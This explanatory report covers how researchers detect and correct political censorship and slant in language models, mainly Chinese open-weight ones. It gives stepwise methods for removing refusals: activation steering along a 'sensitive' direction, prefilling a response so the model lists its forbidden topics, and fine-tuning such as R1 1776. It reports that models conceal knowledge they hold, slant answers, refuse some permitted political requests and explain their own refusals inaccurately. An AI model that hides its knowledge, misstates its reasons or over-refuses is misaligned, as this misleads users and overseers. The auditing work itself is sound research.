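If post-training only teaches a model to hold back what it learned earlier, the knowledge should still be in the weights. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for it in nine small open-weight models (3.8 to 9.4 billion weights) from five organisations. Eight, including one of DeepSeek's distilled models, came from Chinese developers, and the ninth was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

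GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The model therefore contained the facts, but whether it gave them depended on the language of the question.

Frank separates two steps that could produce this behaviour. In the first, detection, the model's internal signals register that a question is politically sensitive. In the second, routing, the model turns those signals into a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one.

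To study detection, Frank used probes, which are simple programs that try to classify a text from a model's internal signals. The probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 ordinary ones in all nine models, but this is not evidence of detection. They separated food from technology just as well, and they still succeeded when Frank shuffled the labels at random. With only 48 examples and thousands of numbers describing each, a probe can find a way to split the examples into almost any two groups.

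In a harder and more informative test, Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best point in each of eight models, the probes were right 94% to 100% of the time, while probes trained with shuffled labels did no better than chance. The probes were right 99% of the time in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, although nobody had told Microsoft to censor Tiananmen. A model can therefore recognise a sensitive subject without censoring it, so an auditor can't treat recognition as proof of censorship.

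Frank then tried to remove the signal in four models. At a chosen point inside the model, a long list of numbers, *h*, represents what the model is processing. Frank averaged these lists for the sensitive prompts and for the ordinary ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction, *v*. The model then continues with an altered list:

*h′ = h − α(h · v)v*

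The term *h · v* measures how strongly the signal is present, and *α* sets the strength of the change. A strength of 1 would remove the signal exactly. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse the signal. At a strength of 2 most refusals remained, at 8 they were gone, and at 20 the text began to become incoherent.

Frank reports that three of the four models gave accurate answers once he had removed the signal, but they had not been very inaccurate before. In a panel of 32 answers, human raters judged 15 accurate before the change and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. The three models, one of them Microsoft's, had refused only 4% to 10% of a broader set of prompts before the change. This part of the study therefore only weakly supports the idea that the knowledge survives.

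The method failed on Qwen3-8B, which had more censorship to remove. The model stopped refusing but gave false accounts of history, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's signal for "sensitive" is not separate from its facts about the event. Another possible cause is the strength of the intervention, since the 96 answers include some from the highest settings.

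This result fits a warning in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) against thinking of post-training as a filter that can be removed to leave a neutral model. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

### From refusals to slanted answers

Frank also compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. He asked each model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

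| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The refusal rate went from 6% to 25% and then to zero, while the slant rose to the top of the scale. On similar questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University, the models scored about 1. On a test that counted only refusals, the newest Qwen models would have appeared the least censored, even though they were the most slanted.

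Frank calls this a suggestive trend, which is about right because the fall from 25% to zero amounts to four questions. The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in another part of the study labelled 43 answers as evasive when a human rater agreed about only 14. The paper also shows how misleading a small sample can be. In a first test with eight sensitive questions, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than comparable Western ones. With 32 questions, the margin shrank to 9 points.

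Human raters confirmed that the older Qwen model slants its answers. They classed 94% of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers to 32 prompts as propaganda, and 78% of those from the distilled DeepSeek model. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models, but they asked in English and looked for refusals and stock answers, whereas Frank's raters looked for government framing in Chinese answers. DeepSeek built this distilled model on one of Alibaba's, so the slant may come from Alibaba's model rather than from R1. Someone who tested the distilled model only in English could easily conclude that it needed no correction.

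### System prompts

A system prompt can change a model's politics without any training. In May 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses had steered it towards the topic. The change, which xAI called unauthorised, had altered Grok's prompt, and fixing it meant editing the prompt again.

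Only xAI could make that edit for Grok's users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model writes the prompt for their own copy. Lin's point that one model can support very different products therefore applies to censorship too. A company could download a fairly neutral model and tell it to praise the government, and its users might blame the weights instead of the prompt.

### Service filters

DeepSeek's filter was unusually easy to see because it acted after the answer had begun to appear. Besides the vanishing answers about Tiananmen, Meyer saw the app write several paragraphs on human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then replace them with the same apology. The model in the app had evidently produced an answer that DeepSeek did not want users to read.

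Meyer's laptop test is less clear evidence about the filter, because the laptop ran a small distilled model rather than the one in the app. The laptop model provided information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 would not. It refused to discuss Xi's bad deeds but answered the same question about Donald Trump. No DeepSeek filter could have caused that refusal, since nothing on the laptop passed through DeepSeek's servers.

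Naseh and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the weights in their test of V3. They ran the full model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, outside DeepSeek's control, and it still gave stock answers or refusals to 1,344 of the 10,030 prompts. The censorship came from V3's weights, unless Microsoft had added its own Chinese political filter, which seems unlikely.

Filters that act before the model sees a question are harder to identify. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that sensitive prompts sent to Alibaba's closed Qwen3 Max returned error messages instead of answers, and concludes that a filter had intercepted them. Frank also found that several Qwen services returned too many errors to test. Errors can have causes unrelated to censorship, so an auditor needs to check whether harmless prompts of the same length go through. Even then, the auditor learns only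 about the filter, and the model behind it might have answered.

### What the Chinese rules cover

China's regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their chatbots. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that most research on bias instead concerns leanings that models pick up from society.

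Article 4 requires the services to uphold the "core socialist values" and bans them from generating content that undermines national unity or, in the translation given by *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, would "incite the splitting of the country". A chatbot that described Taiwan as an independent country would be risky for its provider. The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, including when they select training data and design algorithms.

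Under Article 2, the rules apply to services that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

Neither article mentions publishing weights. On a plain reading, a laboratory that only uploaded a model for others to download would not be providing a service, although other Chinese laws on online content might still apply. DeepSeek can't rely on this exemption for its chatbot, which is open to the Chinese public. The company could in theory train a censored model for the chatbot and release an uncensored one, but using the same weights for both is cheaper. Chinese businesses that build public chatbots on R1 have to obey the rules too, and they probably prefer a model that already does most of the required censoring.

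The rules also don't stop Perplexity, an American company, from offering a corrected copy of R1 to Americans. But Chinese law can still affect Americans who use the original. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) observes that a restriction on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a restriction in the weights comes with every copy. Its experiments could not separate the two, a common problem in studies that test models only through their answers.

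### Which layers outsiders can undo

Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware removes the developer's service filter and system prompt without retraining the model. Using a copy on another company's servers has the same effect, unless that company has added its own filter or system prompt. Users of a closed model can't run it without its filters.

Post-training changes a model's weights, so someone who downloads R1 also downloads its stock account of Taiwan. A well-chosen prompt may get around this in one conversation, but a lasting correction means altering the weights. That correction has to change slanted answers as well as refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that a popular technique for removing refusals from open-weight models left their bias about Taiwan in place.

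If the pre-training text left out a subject, making the model more willing to answer won't help, and someone has to supply the missing facts. Outsiders can sometimes rule out this problem by asking in another language or script. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites a benchmark on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed all ten opening questions about Taiwan in the Traditional Chinese characters used there, but only one when the same questions were in the Simplified characters of mainland China. K3 can evidently produce acceptable answers, so it doesn't need new facts about Taiwan. When a model never answers correctly, the cause is less certain. Experiments can reveal suppressed knowledge, but if they find none, the model may still have it.

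A slant from pre-training is a different problem, because the model may contain the facts along with much more propaganda. Outsiders can't remove the propaganda from the original training text, but they can train the model further on other material. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers with 6,400 documents, and a similar number of independent reports might shift a small model the other way. This might not work as well on a model the size of R1, which has about 50 times as many weights.

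Tiananmen is unlikely to be missing from any large model, since a developer would have to filter out accounts of it in English and many other languages. Models are more likely to lack events that were reported only in Chinese, in articles that censors have since deleted from the web. American models could lack these events too, even if their developers never chose to exclude them. Correcting such a gap depends on someone having saved the text. China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, archives articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 of them to find topics for testing R1.

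## How outsiders detect bias and censorship

Naseh and colleagues used those deleted articles to decide what to ask R1. Choosing questions is the first step of an outside audit, which works on open-weight and closed models alike. The steps are usually these:

1. Choose questions on which the model might be biased or censored.
2. Vary one feature and keep everything else the same. The feature could be the model, the language or the country named in the question.
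3. Repeat each question, because a model can answer it differently each time.
4. Score the answers, for instance as refusals, errors or slanted answers.
5. Compare the scores with a reference, such as another model's answers or a list of facts.

Any of these steps can mislead. A model that refuses a third of questions about Tiananmen may be censoring that subject, or it may refuse questions about any massacre at the same rate. Much of the skill in designing an audit is telling such cases apart.

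### Censorship, training text and language

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the journal PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They took their topics from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked individually, and Human Rights Watch reports. This meant they didn't have to guess what the government considers sensitive. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

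When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key components of the correct one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, were in the same range as the GPT models (6% to 10%). One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That may be censorship, but models also invent facts about people they know little about.

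Pan and Xu tried to rule out two other explanations for the refusals. If Chinese training text were the cause, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Every model did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for a different market, they should also do badly on less sensitive questions. On 30 such questions, about subjects like regulations and top leaders, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. The second test is more convincing, because a model could learn to refuse from Chinese text and then refuse in English too.

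Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the August 2023 rules, refused least, but it was also developed at a university, which could also explain the difference.

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. In October 2026 a company called Interpretic AI put the same questions, in Chinese, to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic judged that the model had censored 98 of the 113 questions it treated as sensitive, or 87%, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The company did not disclose which model had judged the answers or whether any person had checked them. It also had an interest in reporting a high figure, because it was releasing its own version of Qwen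 with the censorship removed.

### Refusals to criticise governments

American models can hold back criticism of Beijing too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds, but says Meta had no role in the research.

The researchers asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers made every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional content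 filters off, so a service filter is less likely to have caused the refusals. They counted a flyer that praised its target or took no position as a refusal.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about freer ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The uncertainty is large, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The average also hides big differences between models:

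| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the Board's main text. A separate table on Taiwan conflicts with them for the Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models, apparently because some rows have the wrong model names.

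Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed American model, had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model. It wrote a flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, and never when the target was Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand. In some refusals, it cited a rule against targeting any political leader, which it evidently did not follow. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

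Several models also refused unusually often when the subject was Taiwan, which protects free speech, so local law alone can't explain the refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places. It may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject wherever the question comes from.

The gap appeared only when the researchers asked for critical material. When they asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. But the models more often advised against protesting in restrictive places, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for freer places. Many of these warnings may therefore reflect concern for the user more than sympathy for the government. That explanation is less likely for DeepSeek V3.2, whose 60 answers to opinion questions about China were all pro-government.

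The Oversight Board could not determine why any model answered as it did. Biased training text, post-training and deliberate restrictions could all produce the same answers, and the researchers saw only the answers. Outsiders could investigate Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models further because their weights are public. They would need Anthropic's cooperation to do the same with Claude.

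### Telling censorship from general caution

A model that refuses many political requests may just be cautious about anything that looks harmful. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, from September 2026, tested this by pairing 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. It compared four Chinese models with four American ones using this formula:

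*D = (C₁ − C₂) − (U₁ − U₂)*

*C₁* is how often the Chinese models refused the political requests, and *C₂* is how often they refused the others. *U₁* and *U₂* are the same rates for the American models. If the Chinese models were merely more cautious in general, *D* would be about zero.

The difference of 18.4 percentage points between the two groups of models is not good evidence of political censorship, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9 points. A comparison between countries can therefore depend almost entirely on which few models the auditor picks.

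The same team's second experiment provides much stronger evidence, because it compared each model with itself. The researchers asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the name of the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain these differences, because the requests were otherwise the same. The American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies.

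In the experiment, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of the requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism, and these models behave in a similar way.

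*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) used another control to separate censorship from caution. It asked 19 models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash's posts conveyed 96% of the harmless facts but only 18% of the critical claims. Kimi K3 fell from 88% to 24%, while GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 conveyed more of the critical claims (83%) than the harmless facts (70%), so its refusals probably come from caution about political posts in general.

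In the same test, Moonshot's API returned a content-filter error for 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Outsiders could tell that the filter caused these refusals because the error message identified it.

### When a slanted model answers

Counting refusals works less well on the newest models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI asked current Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. Instead, they often endorsed the government's official position, as the newest Qwen models Frank tested had. However, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes".

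Several features of the test changed the results:

- *Language.* Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models.
- *Deployment context.* Vals AI added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Naming the US generally made the answers less favourable to China, and for some models naming mainland China made them more favourable.
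- *Answer format.* Forcing a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. It also led more models to reason about which answer the tester expected.
- *Software around the model.* Chinese models usually showed less of a lean when they ran inside tools for coding agents.

An auditor who tests a model in English, with no system prompt, may therefore get a very different result from a user in Shanghai. Companies that plan to build a product on a model should test it in the language and software their customers will use.

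Political bias can also appear in tasks that don't seem political. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who had not asked about Taiwan's status could easily miss this.

Bias can be even harder to spot in computer code. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and corrects models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same small web service many times, changing only the system prompt's description of the client. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* reports that attackers could break into 70% of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. However, Hirundo chose this task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, which makes a chance result more likely. The company also sells help with such problems. By 1 November 2026, nobody appeared to have replicated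 the finding.

### Finding topics that nobody thought to test

A fixed list of questions can only expose problems that the auditor has thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead got the models to suggest topics. They wrote the opening words of a model's response so that it would continue with a list of subjects it avoids. Models can make up such lists, so a program checked each suggestion by having the model write six requests about the topic and then answer them. If at least half failed, the topic counted as forbidden and became a starting point for the next round, much as a web crawler follows links from one page to the next.

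To measure how much the search missed, Rager's team needed a model whose forbidden topics they already knew. They chose Tulu 3, a small model whose published safety training data taught it to refuse or carefully handle 36 kinds of request. The team reports finding 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although its own breakdown by category adds up to 30. Without the published data, nobody could have known whether 31 was nearly all of the topics or a small fraction.

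Asking Tulu 3 to list its forbidden topics turned up 28, so the search seemed hardly necessary for that model. But on a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, asking missed the politically sensitive Chinese topics, while the search found refusals on subjects including Taiwan, Tibet, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. Naseh and colleagues had seen almost no refusals in the distilled models, perhaps because they used different questions and a different test for refusal. The search also found refusals in a compressed version of Perplexity's R1 1776 that Perplexity's fixed set of questions had missed.

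To run the search, a researcher must be able to set the first words of a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and Anthropic's API allowed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the APIs for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did not. The search also detects only refusals, so it would miss most of the slanted answers that Vals AI found. It can't show whether a developer intended a refusal, but for Tulu 3, a researcher can look that up in the training data.

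In February 2026, the China Media Project (2026) adapted the technique to look for slant in Alibaba's Qwen. It asked about China's international reputation and started the model's reasoning with a line about remembering its fine-tuning. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), Qwen3 then described guidelines for keeping its answer positive. This is suggestive, but the opening line implied that such instructions existed, so the model may have generated false ones. Rager and colleagues warn that supplied words can bias the result, which is why they tested every suggestion separately.

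### Who decides what is neutral

Auditors can fairly easily agree that a model has refused to answer, but they need some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like before they can call one slanted.

Established facts are the safest reference for detecting bias, because few people would defend a false claim as a matter of perspective. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models with ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. But ten claims are a small sample, and all of them favoured Beijing, so the test can't show whether the models handle other falsehoods just as badly.

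Many political questions have no such reference. In September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave a balanced answer in only 17% to 41% of cases and otherwise repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. Someone had to decide what a balanced answer about Taiwan should include, and readers in Taipei and Beijing would probably disagree about that.

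Vals AI discloses its standard, which counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Readers can therefore judge the results for themselves, but not everyone would accept a score of zero as neutral. A different standard can produce a very different ranking. The American company Gloo scored models on how well their answers fitted a Christian worldview, and The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models in Christian values* (2025) reports that models from Alibaba and DeepSeek made the top six.

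Auditors can avoid defining neutrality by comparing answers in pairs. In *Cross-Model Audit*, an online follow-up to their *Nature* study, Waight and colleagues gave nine models 828 political prompts in Chinese and English. A judge model then picked the answer more favourable to the government or leader in question. They treated each model in each language as a separate contestant, 18 in all, and worked out a score for each from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. In this method, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a contestant with score *a* gives a more favourable answer than one with score *b* is:

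*P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)*

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The scores show roughly how much more favourable one model is to a government than another, but not which is right. The most critical model in the group could be unfairly hostile or still too favourable.

### How automated judges err

Auditors cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they score them with software and check a sample by hand. Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short responses for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", which matched human judgements more than 90% of the time. Their automated measure of accuracy matched human judgements only 83% of the time. An 83% match is good enough to take DeepSeek's 22% rate of inaccurate answers seriously, but not to distinguish a model with a rate of 8% from one with 10%.

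The Oversight Board did better by training a separate classifier for each type of request and testing them on 390 answers that people had labelled independently. The classifiers were right 97% of the time, and their mistakes showed no pattern by model or country. The lack of a pattern matters because scattered errors mostly make real differences harder to detect, while errors concentrated on one model can create a false difference.

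Quelle and colleagues found an example of the second kind. Their judge, a model from the French company Mistral, agreed with people 92.3% of the time overall. But Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to add unrequested advice about journalistic ethics to its posts, which the judge counted as watering down the claim, so Haiku scored only 70% on harmless facts. An auditor who saw only the score might conclude that Haiku had refused nearly a third of the requests.

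Auditors measuring slant also have to decide how to treat refusals. In *Model Audit*, Waight and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of their prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%. Their original method kept those prompts. If a model refused in English but answered in Chinese, the judge would usually pick the Chinese answer as more favourable, even if it was fairly neutral. The updated audit drops those prompts, which avoids that error but may remove the questions on which a model is most heavily censored. Vals AI lets readers choose whether a refusal counts as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all.

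A judge model may have political leanings of its own. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so each judge scored models from its own company. *Cross-Model Audit* used one American judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and one Chinese judge, DeepSeek V3.2, and reported each judge's results as well as a combined score. Both judges are open-weight models, so other researchers can repeat the scoring exactly.

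### Developers' own bias scores

AI companies also measure political bias, mostly in terms of the American left and right. In November 2025 Anthropic published an automated test of even-handedness in which a model is prompted to argue opposite sides of the same issue. In one example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model has to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens healthcare. A model scores well if both answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

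Fortune (2025) lists the first results: 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's own model did not score highest, which is mildly reassuring. Anthropic also published the prompts and the method, so outsiders can rerun the test on any model they can access. In a 2026 update, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

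OpenAI's claim is harder to use. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models. That result doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with other companies' models. In the same article, Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Even-handedness is a reasonable standard when both sides have a respectable case, but it works badly when one side is wrong. A model that argued equally well that the Tiananmen massacre did and did not happen would get a high score. A developer can also train its models towards its own test. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and writes the same aim into the system prompt of its chat app, so a good score on the company's test partly shows that Claude does what it was trained and told to do.

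Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test but had the widest gap of any model in the Oversight Board's figures above. Llama 4 Maverick, from the family that scored 66% in Anthropic's test, had a smaller gap. The two tests don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's concerns opposing arguments about an issue and the Board's concerns criticism of different governments. The Board also replaced Anthropic's system prompt with a generic one, so users of the Claude app may get different answers. Anthropic's method could easily cover the Board's question too, by asking a model for a protest flyer against Donald Trump and another against Xi Jinping, then comparing the two.

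## How outsiders change an open-weight model

Outsiders who have a model's weights can correct it as well as audit it. They can train a copy on new examples, or alter the model's internal signals while it runs. Perplexity trained DeepSeek's R1 on the subjects that DeepSeek had censored. Other researchers have used examples unrelated to China and still recovered censored facts.

### Training on the disputed topics

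Perplexity made R1 1776 in February 2025 by fine-tuning R1 on pairs of questions and answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the work went like this:

1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that spots text about those topics in several languages.
3. With the classifier, it found 40,000 prompts that very probably concerned one of the topics. It discarded any that contained personal information.
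4. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, including reasoning in R1's usual style.
5. It fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training it on answers alone might have weakened that habit and its skill at mathematics, so there was good reason to include the reasoning. The fourth step also added Perplexity's own account of the facts to the model. Whoever wrote the 40,000 answers about China's most disputed subjects largely decided what the new model tells people about them, and Perplexity's model card does not identify the writers.

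In one example that eWeek reports, the question was how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

To test R1 1776 more widely, Perplexity gave it and several other models about 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics. Human and AI judges rated how evasive or censored the answers were. By their ratings, R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the prompts and R1 1776 censored none. DeepSeek's V3 censored roughly 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, o3-mini 1% and GPT-4o none.

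All these figures come from Perplexity, which did not disclose how much of the judging was done by people. The judges looked for evasion, so a frank but factually wrong answer could have passed. The prompts also covered topics that Perplexity already knew China censors, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence about other topics. V3's result depends heavily on the choice of prompts and judges. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored 13.4% of their English prompts, less than a fifth of Perplexity's figure, even though they had picked prompts that R1 censored.

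Perplexity also checked whether the training had damaged R1's other abilities. On three standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult math competition problems, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. These results are also the company's own, but they are easier to trust than the censorship figures because the tests are public and have fixed answers, and anyone with enough hardware can run both models on them.

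The 40,000 training answers for R1 1776 supplied the facts that R1 had been leaving out, so R1 1776 can't show whether R1's weights already contained them. That question matters for Stanley's claim, though hardly to someone who just wants a better account of Tiananmen. Outsiders who have to write out every missing fact can correct only the subjects they have thought of, but if the facts are still in the weights, a more general kind of training might get the model to state them.

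### Training on honesty about other subjects

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this second possibility in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They were mainly interested in methods for getting truthful answers out of models. Earlier researchers had tested such methods on models they had trained to conceal something, and those models may be unrealistically easy to expose. Censored Chinese models offered a more natural test because they give false answers without researchers having trained them to.

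The team used two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, one with 32 billion weights and one with 8 billion, both small enough for a single GPU. It built the test in several steps:

- GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, such as Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), Tiananmen and the treatment of the Uyghurs.
- The larger Qwen model answered all 960 questions five times. The team kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, used ten to tune its methods and held back 90 for the test.
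- GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that does not censor these topics, answered each question 20 times. The team extracted separate facts from these answers, dropped any that appeared fewer than three times, and had a Google model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts.

For a question about the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, for example, the list included candles and the image of "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks. An AI judge then recorded which listed facts each Qwen answer mentioned, left out or contradicted.

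The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that encourage honesty in general. In some, a system prompt told the model to deceive the user, but the model answered honestly. In others, the model admitted to having deceived the user in its previous answer. None of the examples concerned the censored topics.

After the training, the 8-billion-weight model's answers yielded 73% of the facts on the list, up from 26%. The researchers asked each question ten times, pooled the answers, and counted a fact only if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Someone who asks each question only once will therefore get fewer of the facts.

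The result is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights, because a model can't learn what happened to Falun Gong from examples that never mention it. Some of the examples came from Western models, which might have passed on some of their outlook, so Casademunt and colleagues had the censored models generate the training examples themselves, which generally worked better. The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers told a censored model that one of its own answers came from another model and asked whether it was accurate, its verdicts were almost as reliable as those of GPT-4.1-mini.

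The team preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly, because those showed that it knew the answer. If Alibaba had removed a subject from the pre-training text, Qwen would never have answered questions about it correctly, so the test was unlikely to include them. The study therefore shows that general training can undo suppression, but not how often suppression is the problem.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty examples, so training examples may not need to focus on honesty. But honesty scores fell when the team used the same everyday questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model, which suggests that further training doesn't remove censorship regardless of its content. An outsider who wants to correct a model therefore has to be careful about who or what writes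 the training answers, even for everyday questions.

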